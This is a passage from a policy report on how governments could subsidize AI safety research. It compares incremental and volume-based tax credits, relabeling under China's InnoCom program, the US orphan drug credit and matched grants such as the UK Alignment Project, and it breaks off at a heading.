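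The researchers expect more relabeling under a credit because tax officials would have to spread audits across every company that does research, whereas InnoCom lets them concentrate on applicants. That argument is weaker for a safety credit, because only a few frontier developers would make large claims and officials could audit all of them closely.

Relabeling is especially costly when a credit covers only increases in spending. In the earlier example, a 20% credit raises a developer's safety research from $100 million to $120 million. If 24.2% of what the developer reports is relabeled, it claims $158 million. An incremental credit with a base of $100 million then costs $11.7 million instead of $4 million, and each dollar of subsidy produces $1.71 of new research instead of $5. A volume-based credit costs $31.7 million instead of $24 million, and each dollar produces 63 cents of new research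 instead of 83 cents. The incremental credit still produces more research per dollar, but it loses most of its advantage because all of the relabeled spending is above the base.

No one knows what share an AI developer would relabel. The Chinese companies were manufacturers that could get a large tax cut by reporting slightly more research spending, while a developer claiming a credit would gain only 20 cents for each relabeled dollar. But safety research is harder to distinguish from other work on the same model than office furniture is from research.

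### Costs that a developer could move into safety

A developer could inflate its claimed safety spending without inventing any costs. The costs below are real and arguably related to safety, and the developer would pay most of them even without a subsidy.

| Cost | How it could become "safety research" | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Product testing | Checking that a coding assistant gives correct answers becomes "reliability evaluation" | The product team ordered the tests, and its own testing budget fell by a similar amount |
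| Content filtering | Running filters on customers' messages becomes "misuse research" | Chip use rises and falls with customer traffic |
| Shared computing | The safety team is charged for idle chips, or for a large share of a cluster that several teams use | Logs of computing jobs do not support the share, or the share changed just before the accounts closed |
| General training | Training a chatbot to be helpful becomes "alignment research" | The trained model went straight into a product, or the company described the same run as a capability improvement elsewhere |
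| Managers' pay | An executive's time is assigned mostly to safety | Calendars, reporting lines and project approvals suggest otherwise |

Anthropic excluded the computing power for its filters from its own count of safety research, so at least one developer already makes this distinction, though no tax credit was at stake.

The Chinese method would be hard to copy because a spike shows up only among thousands of companies, and there are too few frontier developers. An auditor could still check whether another cost fell when a developer's reported safety spending rose, but the result would be harder to interpret than in China, where a fall in a manufacturer's office costs as its research spending rose was reason for suspicion. If a developer's capability research falls as its safety research rises, the credit may be moving engineers and chips from one to the other, as Congress intended.

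The auditor would therefore need evidence that the work itself had changed. If $50 million really moved to safety research, some engineers should have new projects and some chips should be running different jobs, rather than the same people running the same jobs under a new project code. As a further check, suggested by the British survey, a statistical agency could collect confidential figures on safety staff and chip hours that the tax authority never sees, to judge whether safety research in the industry was growing as fast as the claims. Publishing these totals without exposing individual developers would be difficult, though, because there are so few of them.

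### Why a fixed percentage would recreate the threshold

Suppose Congress cut the tax rate from 21% to 15% for any developer that devoted at least 10% of its research budget to safety. A developer with $5 billion in profit would save $300 million. If its research budget were $10 billion, it would need to report $1 billion of safety research to qualify.

If the developer spends $950 million on safety research, it is in the same position as the Chinese company at 2.9% of sales. Another $50 million, real or relabeled, earns it a $300 million tax cut. If it spends $600 million, it would have to spend $400 million more, which is more than the tax cut is worth. But if it relabels $200 million and spends another $200 million, it comes out $100 million ahead. A developer already spending $1.2 billion gets the $300 million without doing anything new, and could cut its safety research by $200 million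 and still get the full tax cut.

A legal quota, such as one based on Bengio and colleagues' one-third target, has the same problem if a developer pays a large fine for falling just short. So does a minimum share of computing power. The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal may have a similar threshold at the previous year's spending.

A safety percentage would also be easier to manipulate than China's ratio, which divides research by sales. Customers' invoices help verify sales, but no outside party records a developer's total research budget. A developer with $600 million of safety research could reclassify $2 billion of its other research as ordinary operations and raise its safety share from 6% to 7.5%. Losing the ordinary research credit on that $2 billion makes this less attractive, but might not rule it out when $300 million is at stake.

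Chen and colleagues note that a company with unexpectedly high sales may relabel costs to stay above the threshold. Similarly, if a large training run went over budget in December, an AI developer's safety share could fall below 10% even though its safety team had done everything it planned. Relabeling other spending as safety research would be the quickest way to make up the difference.

Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that a smaller tax cut would reduce relabeling but also produce less real research. A better remedy is to remove the jump in tax savings at the spending threshold. A credit that uses a percentage only to set its base has no such jump, because the first dollar spent above the base earns no more credit than the next one.

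## The orphan drug credit: a subsidy for one category of research

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 subsidizes work on treatments for rare diseases, whereas China's program rewards research of almost any kind. The act's tax credit is the model for the safety credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed. Economists have studied how much research the law produced and how companies stretched the category it favors.

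### What the 1983 law offers

Developing a drug costs about the same whether a thousand people need it or a million, but a drug for the smaller group usually earns far less. Companies therefore neglected many rare diseases and left some promising compounds untested. Congress found that only 10 drugs for rare diseases had come to market in the previous decade, as the economist Wesley Yin reports in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006).

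The law at first covered diseases for which a company could not expect US sales to repay the cost of a drug. This was difficult and expensive to prove, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States. According to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019), the health department's inspector general later called that number arbitrary and traced it to estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The limit is still 200,000, although the US population has grown by more than 90 million. Companies can still use the original test for more common diseases.

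To claim the credit, a company must first get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its product an orphan drug. The company has to show that the disease is rare and provide data supporting the scientific case for the treatment, according to *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions targeted by orphan drug designations and approvals*. The FDA does not decide at this stage whether the drug works. Only spending after designation counts toward the credit, according to the FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*.

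The credit covers clinical trials, which test a drug in people, but not the laboratory work that comes before them. The rate was 50% until the end of 2017 and has been 25% since. The credit applies to all qualifying spending, whereas the ordinary research credit applies only to spending above a base amount.

Suppose a profitable company spends $10 million on a trial and deducts whatever the credit doesn't cover. At today's 21% tax rate, the trial costs it about $5.9 million after tax, compared to $7.9 million with the deduction alone. Under the old 50% credit and 35% tax rate, the trial would have cost it about $3.3 million.

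The law also gives an approved orphan drug seven years of market exclusivity. During that time, the FDA won't approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease unless it is clinically superior. A different drug for the disease can still compete, so exclusivity is narrower than a patent and matters most when a drug has no patent or one that is about to expire. The government also offers grants for trials, advice on designing them and a waiver of the FDA's review fees.

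### How many more trials companies ran

Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon ones that had too many patients to qualify. The disease names came from a list that the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a patients' organization, published soon after the law passed. Using this early list excluded any "new" diseases that companies might later have defined to qualify. Yin used trade directories to count new trials and treated 1984 as the year the law took effect in practice.

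| | New trials per year, 1981–1983 | New trials per year, 1984–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 11 | 72 |
| Comparison diseases | 19 | 70 |

Trials for rare diseases rose more than sixfold, but those for the comparison diseases also more than tripled. Allowing for that general growth, Yin estimates that the law raised the rate of new trials for rare diseases by 68%. The estimate is 69% in the version published in 2008, as quoted by the Pacific Research Institute (2017).

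A 68% increase implies that about 60% of the later trials would have happened without the law. If all trials cost the same and companies claimed the 50% credit on every one, each dollar of credit produced about 81 cents of spending on new trials. That is close to the 83 cents in the earlier example of a volume-based credit for safety research. Limiting a credit to neglected research doesn't prevent windfalls, because some companies were already doing that research.

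Yin had only three years of data from before the law took effect, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster, in percentage terms, than trials for the comparison diseases. Between 1981 and 1983, rare-disease trials rose from 7 to 16 a year, while comparison trials rose from 15 to 24. Some of the 68% may therefore reflect this earlier trend.

A second test doesn't depend on those years. Six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, passed the 200,000-patient limit between 1990 and 1992. After they stopped qualifying, the rate of new trials for them fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases. The sample is small, but the drop supports the view that companies responded to the law.

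The law raised the rate of new trials by 182% in its first three years, but the effect later fell by more than half. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, the rate doubled and then dropped back, probably because companies were testing drugs they had previously shelved. For diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, the initial increase was larger and most of it lasted. But only nine diseases fell in that range, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

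Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, concludes that tax credits seem to do less where potential sales are small, because they reduce a company's costs without increasing its revenue. Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2020), in *R&D and market size*, report a similar pattern in FDA designations from 1983 to 2016. They estimate that the gap in yearly designations between the most and least common of the rare diseases was 5.6 times larger after 2008 than in 1983–1992. They suggest making the incentives more generous for rarer diseases instead of offering the same incentives for every disease below a single prevalence threshold.

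The number of orphan drugs has grown greatly. The FDA approved 274 from 2006 to 2015, and about half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their kind, according to Bagley and colleagues. Designations rose from fewer than 100 a year before 2003 to 476 in 2017. But genetics advanced and drug prices rose over the same period, so these totals don't show how much the law contributed.

### Slicing common diseases into rare ones

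By June 2003 the FDA had made 1,228 orphan designations, and 40% of them were for subdivisions of diseases on the NORD list. Titan Pharmaceuticals, for example, obtained a designation for a late-stage Parkinson's disease treatment. Fewer than 200,000 Americans had reached that stage, but many more had Parkinson's.

Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses, known as off-label uses. A company could therefore claim the credit for a small group of patients and later sell the drug to a much larger one. Yin uses Titan as an example but gives no evidence that the company intended this. The strategy is less attractive for very common diseases because companies can't advertise off-label uses and would lose more sales as a result.

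Slicing can also make medical sense, since some drugs work only in patients with a particular mutation. To tell slicing done for medical reasons from slicing done to get the credit, Yin looked at which diseases companies sliced. After the law took effect, trials for qualifying slices of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients rose by 462% relative to slices of more common diseases. When the six diseases passed the limit, trials for slices of them rose by 285%, while trials for the whole diseases fell. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for slices of common diseases more than three times as often as drugs for traditional rare diseases with similar numbers of patients.

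Yin estimates that artificial slices accounted for at least 25% of the trials the law appeared to generate. At least 10% were trials companies would have run anyway under the name of the common disease, which is relabeling in the strict sense. The other 15% were new trials, but for drugs whose markets were too large to need the subsidy.

By comparison, relabeling made up roughly 70% of the increase in research reported under China's InnoCom program. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yin's 10% is a minimum and counts trials instead of money. But it makes sense that relabeling would be less common under the orphan credit, whose weak point is the definition of a disease, because a company can't turn office costs into a clinical trial by moving them to another account.

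Genetics has since made that definition harder to enforce. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) reports that orphan designations roughly doubled in a decade, and that more of them were for groups of patients identified by a biological marker such as a mutation. Drugs for such groups made up 16% of orphan approvals in 2009–2015, according to Bagley and colleagues.

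Their study of Humira, the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017, shows how hard it is to separate useful research from gaming. The FDA first approved Humira for rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease, and later for four rare ones. Insurance data showed little change in its use for juvenile arthritis or childhood Crohn's disease after those approvals, which suggests that doctors learned little from the trials. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a skin disease, spending on the drug rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million within a year of approval. Insurers' rules may explain part of either result. Still, the benefit to patients seems to have differed greatly between these approvals, even though the company, drug and legal route were the same.

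### Separating the credit from market exclusivity

Yin attributes the increase in trials to the tax credit and leaves market exclusivity out of the analysis, because companies could patent most orphan drugs. That assumption is questionable, because a later count cited by Bagley and colleagues found that exclusivity outlasted every patent on half of the orphan drugs approved in 1985–1994, compared with 18% of those approved in 2005–2014. Exclusivity was therefore probably valuable to many companies in the years Yin studied.

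Drug companies often say exclusivity matters most. Crowley, an industry executive, told BioCentury (2024) that it was the law's most powerful incentive for the drug company Amicus, although the credit also helped with the high cost of trials.

Supporters of the credit often cite a 2015 white paper by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, NORD and the drug industry group BIO. It estimated that without the credit, companies would have developed a third fewer orphan drugs over 30 years, according to Global Genes' *New White Paper from BIO, NORD, and EY Finds Orphan Drug Tax* (2015). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported the difference as 67 drugs. The estimate covers only the credit's effect, but it comes partly from groups with a strong interest in keeping the credit.

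The 2017 tax law makes it easier to separate the effects of the two incentives, because it halved the credit to 25% and left exclusivity unchanged. RAPS reported that the House bill would have abolished the credit and the Senate's would have cut it to 27.5%. The final cut was expected to save the government $32.5 billion over ten years. If the credit alone had caused the 68% increase Yin found, halving it should have reduced trials by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

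Yang's Emory University thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (2022), found that the cut was associated with fewer drug candidates in development. This is weak evidence that the credit mattered, because the same law lowered the corporate tax rate and changed other business taxes, which may have affected orphan drug developers differently from other drug companies.

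A more convincing study would compare companies and drugs for which the two incentives have different values. Exclusivity adds almost nothing to a drug with a strong patent that will last another 12 years, and the credit does little for a company that won't owe tax for a decade. If trials fell after 2017 mainly at profitable companies, and fell as much for drugs with long patents as for those without, that would be good evidence that the credit itself had been paying for research.

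The European Union provides a rougher comparison. It offers ten years of exclusivity but no union-wide tax credit, and its approvals of orphan drugs have also risen quickly. Exclusivity and high prices may therefore attract a lot of research by themselves. But companies sell many of the same drugs in Europe and the United States, so the American credit may have helped pay for treatments that Europe later approved.

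Taxpayers fund the credit, while patients and insurers pay the higher prices that exclusivity allows. For about 30 years, doctors had prescribed amifampridine off-label for two rare neuromuscular diseases. After European regulators approved it as an orphan drug, its price rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year. Bagley and colleagues think tax credits are the better tool in some cases, partly because the government can more easily take them back.

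### The cost of the credit and who deserves it

The credit cost far more than officials expected. In 2006 Yin cited a government projection of nearly $1 billion over the next ten years. By 2017 the Treasury estimated that companies were claiming $2.3 billion in a single year.

Critics also object that some of the money goes to very profitable drugs. 1% Steps for Health Care Reform's *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) reports that six of the ten highest-revenue drugs in the United States had an orphan designation. This figure overstates the problem, because a drug counts even if its orphan use is minor. More than 90% of Humira's sales, for example, were for common diseases, and the credit covers only trials for rare ones. A stronger objection is that high prices now make many rare diseases profitable without help. The median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times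 the median for other drugs.

Defenders of the credit reply that a few successes have to pay for many failures. Center Forward (2025), a group that argues against weakening the law, reports that more than 90% of experimental drugs never win approval. It also warns that the 2017 cut threatens the cash flow of small companies that spend most of their revenue on research. This second argument is less persuasive because a company with no taxable profit usually has to wait to use the credit. Tim Coté, who directed the FDA's orphan drug office, told The Scientist (*The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*) that many drugs would never have been developed without the law's incentives, but he was speaking of all the incentives together, not just the credit.

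One compromise is to make companies repay the credit if a drug sells much better than they predicted, so that officials don't have to guess which drugs will become blockbusters. Japan already requires companies to repay research subsidies on drugs with annual sales above 100 million yen. But repayment reduces the reward for success, which matters to a company developing several risky drugs. Yin, who suggests a similar fee on off-label sales, acknowledges that this fee would discourage companies from looking for new uses.

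Congress has so far left the credit at 25% and the limit at 200,000 patients, as PolicyRisk's *Clinical Testing Expenses for Certain Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions* showed in April 2026. Recent changes affect what companies can earn from a finished drug. In 2022 Congress exempted drugs for a single rare disease from Medicare price negotiations, according to Center Forward's *Rare Diseases / Orphan Drug Act*. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases with no approved use for a common one. In October 2026 the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, which one analyst expected to reduce guesswork for investors, as Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*.

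### Could an agency designate AI safety research?

An expert agency could approve AI safety projects before their costs counted toward a credit. The developer would describe the problem, explain why its method might work, and estimate the staff and computing power it needed. The agency wouldn't have to predict whether the project would succeed, just as the FDA doesn't when it designates an orphan drug.

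Designation would make retroactive relabeling much harder. Work done before designation would earn no credit, so a developer couldn't look through the year's projects in December for some to call safety research. A tax inspector who sees a claim only after the year has ended can't prevent this as easily.

However, a pre-certification procedure for AI safety would have to be fast. A clinical trial follows a written plan for months or years, while AI researchers may change direction after a week of experiments. The agency could designate broad research programs instead of individual projects, but developers could then more easily claim the credit for other work.

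The orphan credit is also easier to check because it covers only clinical trials, which have a written plan, a start date and patients. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a formal evaluation with a fixed set of tests. Most alignment and interpretability research is more like the laboratory work that precedes a trial, and the orphan credit excludes that work. A safety credit limited to evaluations would be easier to check, but it would leave out much of the research that could lead to new methods.

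### No patients to count

An agency would still need a rule for deciding which projects to designate. The FDA can check a company's estimate of patient numbers against published medical research, but safety research has no comparable figure. The designating agency could count the papers or researchers on each topic and favor the neglected ones, but a developer could make a popular topic look neglected by giving part of it a new name.

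Congress's original test, whether sales would repay the cost, is closer to the reason for subsidizing safety research, but it would be even harder to apply to that research than it was to drugs in 1983. A drug has its own sales, but a method for detecting deception might improve a model that a company sells for hundreds of purposes, and nobody could say how much of the revenue came from that method.

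It would be more practical for the agency to publish a list of eligible problems, such as detecting whether a model is sabotaging its overseers' work. The agency would have to review the list often and remove problems that customers had begun paying developers to solve. The 200,000-patient limit has stayed the same for more than 40 years despite changes in the drug market, but a list of AI safety problems could be out of date in two years.

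Developers would also be tempted to split ordinary product development into parts and claim the credit for some of them. A company could, for example, seek designation as safety research for the part of a coding assistant's training that stops it from deleting files without permission.

Yin found signs of slicing in prescription patterns: doctors used some drugs far more widely than the official market would suggest. In AI safety, wide use would not be a sign of abuse, because the aim is to get good methods into as many models as possible. Making developers repay the credit when a method became popular would penalize the most useful research.

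### No approval, and often nothing to sell

The government can use FDA approvals as an imperfect but useful measure of what the orphan drug credit achieves. No agency approves AI safety methods in the same way, and a project can be valuable because it shows that a promising method fails. A government could therefore count the projects it subsidized without knowing whether they made any model safer.

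An AI safety credit would also have no clear point at which to grant a reward like market exclusivity. Exclusivity may be undesirable anyway, because barring other developers from using a proven safety method for seven years would leave their models less safe. The customer credit in the Alabama proposal would avoid that problem, but only if officials had a reliable safety test.

A safety credit would therefore copy only the part of the Orphan Drug Act that lowers costs. This weakens Arbel's argument that the orphan credit changed how rich drug companies spent their next dollar. The companies responded to the law, but it also offered them a temporary monopoly on a drug that might sell for $100,000 a year.

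Much safety research is more like research on the rarest diseases, which produces little to sell even if it succeeds. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $10 million on a method for detecting deception that would be worth $6 million to it. Leaving other taxes aside, a 25% credit would leave the developer $1.5 million short, while a 50% credit would make the project worthwhile. If the method were worth only $1 million to the developer, even the 50% credit would leave it $4 million short.

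A credit is most likely to change the decision on projects that are already close to profitable. In AI safety, those are likely to be reliability improvements that customers notice and will pay for. A government would probably have to pay most of the cost of research that no customer wants to buy.

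## Matched funding: small-firm grants and the UK Alignment Project

A tax credit generous enough to make unprofitable safety research worthwhile for a developer would pay the same high share of everything else the developer claimed. With grants, a government can decide how much to pay for each project. If the grants are matched, officials choose the projects within a fixed budget, and the recipient or a partner has to contribute. A tax credit lets firms choose the projects and commits the Treasury to paying for whatever qualifies, which helps explain why the orphan drug credit cost far more than officials expected.

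If a method for detecting deception costs $10 million to develop but is worth only $1 million to the developer, as in the earlier example, a grant would have to cover a little over $9 million. In Europe, limits on the share of a project's cost that the state may fund could rule out a grant that large.

### How much research a match adds

If a government pays half the cost of a firm's $10 million safety project, the amount of new research depends, taxes aside, on what the firm would have done without the subsidy.

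| What the firm would have done alone | Change in the firm's own spending | New research | New research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$5 million | $10 million | $2 |
| A smaller, $5 million version | None | $5 million | $1 |
| The full $10 million project | −$5 million | None | $0 |

In every row, the firm's records would show a $10 million project, a $5 million grant and $5 million of the firm's own money.

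If a government funds many projects of equal size, and each is either entirely new or one the firm would have completed anyway, then

new research per public dollar = share of projects that are new ÷ share of the cost that the government pays.

With a 50% match, each public dollar produces a dollar of research if half of the projects are new. If 42% are new, the match does about as well as the 20% volume-based credit in the earlier example, which produced 83 cents. Cutting the government's share to 25% would double the research from each public dollar spent on a new project, but firms would find fewer new projects worth doing.

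Firms also adjust their other projects. In *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, Lach (2000) considers the possibilities. A firm short of engineers might start the subsidized $10 million project and shelve another worth $8 million, so that research rises by only $2 million. A firm that would have done the subsidized project anyway, but was short of cash, might spend the $5 million it saves on a second project it couldn't otherwise afford. The subsidy then adds $5 million of research, though not on the project officials chose. Lach also asks whether firms deliberately submit their best projects to free money for weaker ones or for something other than research.

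### What firms did with their grants

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program requires large US research agencies to set aside part of their outside research budgets for small firms. A Phase 1 grant pays for testing an idea, and a larger Phase 2 grant pays for developing it. Firms do not have to match the money, but the program raises the same question of whether they would have done the work anyway.

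Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tried to measure how Phase 2 grants affect private R&D. Firms that do more research also win more grants, so a simple comparison would count research already under way as an effect of the grants. To correct for this, Wallsten used the agencies' SBIR budgets. Agencies must spend their whole SBIR budget, so a firm whose field falls under a well-funded agency tends to win more grants, regardless of the quality of its research.

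In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten reports that each grant, worth about $500,000, was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending, which implies that the grants added no research. Data on this spending were available only for publicly traded companies, which left 81 observations from a sample of 513 firms. The estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about $80,000, which would mean most of the grant funded new research, to one of nearly $1 million. The method also fails if firms in the fields of well-funded agencies were cutting research for some other reason, as defense contractors may have been after the Cold War.

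Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used better data on a different set of firms. Officials at the Department of Energy ranked the applicants in each SBIR competition and funded those above a cutoff. Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, much as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did in Britain. The data run from 1995 to 2013, according to Howell's report for the Department of Energy (2019), and cover the offices for fossil energy and for energy efficiency and renewables.

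A Phase 1 grant, recently about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, reported an increase from 10% to 19%. Winners also filed more patents and earned more revenue, and the effects were larger for firms that had trouble raising money. Howell concluded that investors probably weren't just treating the grant as a mark of quality. *The effects of R&D grants*, by Santoleri and colleagues, supports that conclusion with evidence from more places and industries. In that study, firms that received an official stamp of quality but no money did not improve.

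Phase 2 grants did much less. Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that their only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and Howell found signs that those that did apply were the weaker firms.

Israel's program is the closest of the three to a true match. Firms applied to the Office of the Chief Scientist, which usually paid half of a project's approved budget. It paid 66% for startups in their first two years, up to $250,000 a year, and 30% for improvements to an existing product. If the product sold, the firm repaid the grant through royalties of 3–5% of revenue. The law required the office to fund all eligible proposals without ranking them, and about 70% of applications succeeded.

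The published version of Lach's study, *Do R & D subsidies stimulate or displace private R & D?* (2002), uses a government survey of manufacturers from 1990 to 1995 and reports very different results for small and large firms. At small firms, each shekel of subsidy led to 11 more shekels of the firm's own research spending. At large firms, the estimated effect was negative but could have been due to chance. Because large firms received most of the money, the average effect across all firms was only 0.23 shekels, also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

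By the simple arithmetic above, a 50% match would produce an average of 0.23 if about 60% of the projects were new. The figure of 11 is harder to believe. A match requires a firm to add only one shekel for each shekel it receives, so the small firms would also have had to start a great deal of other research. The working paper gives some reason for caution about all of these numbers. It had put the average effect at 0.41, and one of its simpler comparisons found only 43 cases in five years of a firm gaining a subsidy after a year without one.

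### Why the studies disagree

David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of research on whether public money adds to private research or replaces it, and called the findings ambivalent. Better methods haven't settled the question. *The causal effects of R&D grants* reports that Bronzini and Iachini, like Howell, compared firms just above and below a funding cutoff, but found no effect in the one area they studied.

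Wallsten's and Howell's findings conflict less than they appear to. Wallsten studied Phase 2 grants, which Howell also found achieved little. Howell measured investment, patents and revenue, while Wallsten measured the firm's own research spending. A startup that attracts venture capital after a grant might still have spent less of its own money on the funded project.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how easily each group of firms could raise money. Wallsten's spending result comes from companies that could sell shares to the public, while Howell's large effects come from young firms with an untested idea, and Lach's from small manufacturers. A firm that can't borrow needs the grant to do the project at all, whereas a firm that can borrow may just use it as the cheapest way to pay for a project it had already planned.

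Wallsten notes that SBIR's rules told officials to pick proposals with technical merit and commercial potential, which are the qualities a private investor looks for. An official who follows those rules well will therefore fund many projects that didn't need the money.

A frontier AI developer is much more like Wallsten's listed companies and Lach's large manufacturers than like an energy startup. A $5 million match would not relieve any shortage of cash at a company as well funded as Anthropic. The evidence is more encouraging for small companies that build evaluation tools and for university groups, but these recipients are also the least able to pay half, so there is good reason to ask someone else for the matching money.

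### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The fund pays 100% of a project's eligible costs, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so recipients don't have to provide matching money. Other governments, companies and philanthropies also put money into the fund.

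The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon Web Services supplied £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined, among others. Total funding rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement doesn't give Britain's own share, so it is impossible to calculate how much outside money each public pound attracted.

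Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply for funding, usually £50,000 to £1 million. The terms were less generous for companies. The fund's private investors could offer them equity investment instead of a grant, and a company that had already received more than £315,000 in certain UK public grants over three years could be ineligible. That limit alone would make the fund almost useless as a source of cash for a frontier developer.

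The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and the fund then supported 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 7% of applications succeeded, compared with 70% in Israel, so officials' judgment mattered far more than it did there. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000.

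The three projects that the institute chose as examples are a long way from anything a customer would buy:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
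- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome researchers can predict statistically, in the hope of steering models away from misaligned solutions.

On this evidence, the fund avoided the mistake that Wallsten saw in SBIR, since none of the three projects looks like one that a company had already budgeted for. But the fund's five criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team) didn't include whether the work would go ahead without the money. The institute does ask for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding" in another program, the Challenge Fund, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Applicants can easily promise that their work meets this condition, which is hard for officials to check.

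It is too early to judge the results, because the fund recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and many of the first 60 are still running. One early product is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), a paper on a method that, partway through a model's training, teaches it how to behave. Its acknowledgements list both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, so it is hard to say which of them made the work possible, or whether either could have done so alone.

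The fund's future is uncertain. The British government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar program in 2026 was unlikely. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Several people who ran the fund have left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that will do alignment research itself. A tax credit depends less on a few individuals, although Congress repeatedly let the US research credit lapse before making it permanent.

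### Other pools of money

Two American programs also combine money from different funders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with money from those companies and several philanthropists. That year the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, opened a program on the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid part of the cost.

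| Program | Who pays | Who receives the money | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | Universities, nonprofits and some companies | More than £27 million |
| AI Safety Fund | AI developers and philanthropists | Independent researchers | More than $10 million at launch |
| NSF program | US government and a philanthropy | Mainly universities | $20 million |
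| Grant to Resolution | Coefficient Giving | One nonprofit | Up to $160 million |

The amount in the last row is far larger than the others. The whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, less than a quarter of what one philanthropic funder has offered one organization. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power the group needs. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes another nonprofit, which raised nearly as much from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others in 2025 as the Alignment Project did in its first round.

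A government that matches philanthropic money has to ask whether the donors would have spent it on research anyway, as Lach asked about firms. Schmidt Sciences backs both FAR.AI and the Alignment Project. If it would have given the same sum to alignment research anyway, its contribution to the British fund changed who picked the projects but added no research. Public money also adds no research if a philanthropist would have paid for the best proposals without it. That risk is smaller for projects by economists and physicists new to the field, whom its usual donors might not know.

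Philanthropists can also move faster and accept more failures, because they don't answer to voters. But their money is less dependable if a few donors supply most of it. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources, but is starting with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

### Paying firms, or taking firms' money

"Matching" can mean that the state pays half of a developer's own research, as Israel did with its manufacturers, or that a developer pays into a pool that supports outsiders, as OpenAI did in Britain.

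Suppose a developer and a government each put up $5 million for a $10 million project. The public cost is the same whether the developer's staff or a university does the work. But if the developer does it, the government may be paying for work the developer had already planned, and the developer keeps any results it chooses not to publish. Having a university do the work gives the developer little chance to relabel costs, because the developer never handles the public money. The developer could still cut other grants to outsiders to fund its contribution, which would reduce the gain.

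A pool also avoids much of the objection to giving taxpayers' money to very rich companies, but getting those companies to pay into it is difficult. Every developer can use a published result whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution was about 0.06% of its 2025 revenue.

A government could improve the terms by matching each dollar that developers give. A developer would then pay 50 cents for each dollar of outside research, before any tax deduction, compared with 80 cents under the 20% credit for contributions to an energy research consortium. If matching still attracted little money, the government could make contributions compulsory, but that would be a tax on the industry and would face the opposition such taxes attract.

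Pools and subsidies also pay for different kinds of research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are often as good or better at conceptual and theoretical work that doesn't fit any company's plans. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist and now leads Resolution, once believed that most of the important work belonged inside the companies, but he calls that a bad judgment in *Reflections on AISI*. He blames habit, culture and groupthink for keeping companies' safety research within a narrow range of strategies.

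OpenAI and Irving both have a stake in this argument, but their interests differ and they still largely agree. If they are right, paying developers to do more research would mostly fund the kinds of work they already do. A pool would fund more varied work, but it could not replace experiments that only a developer can run.

### Who sets the agenda

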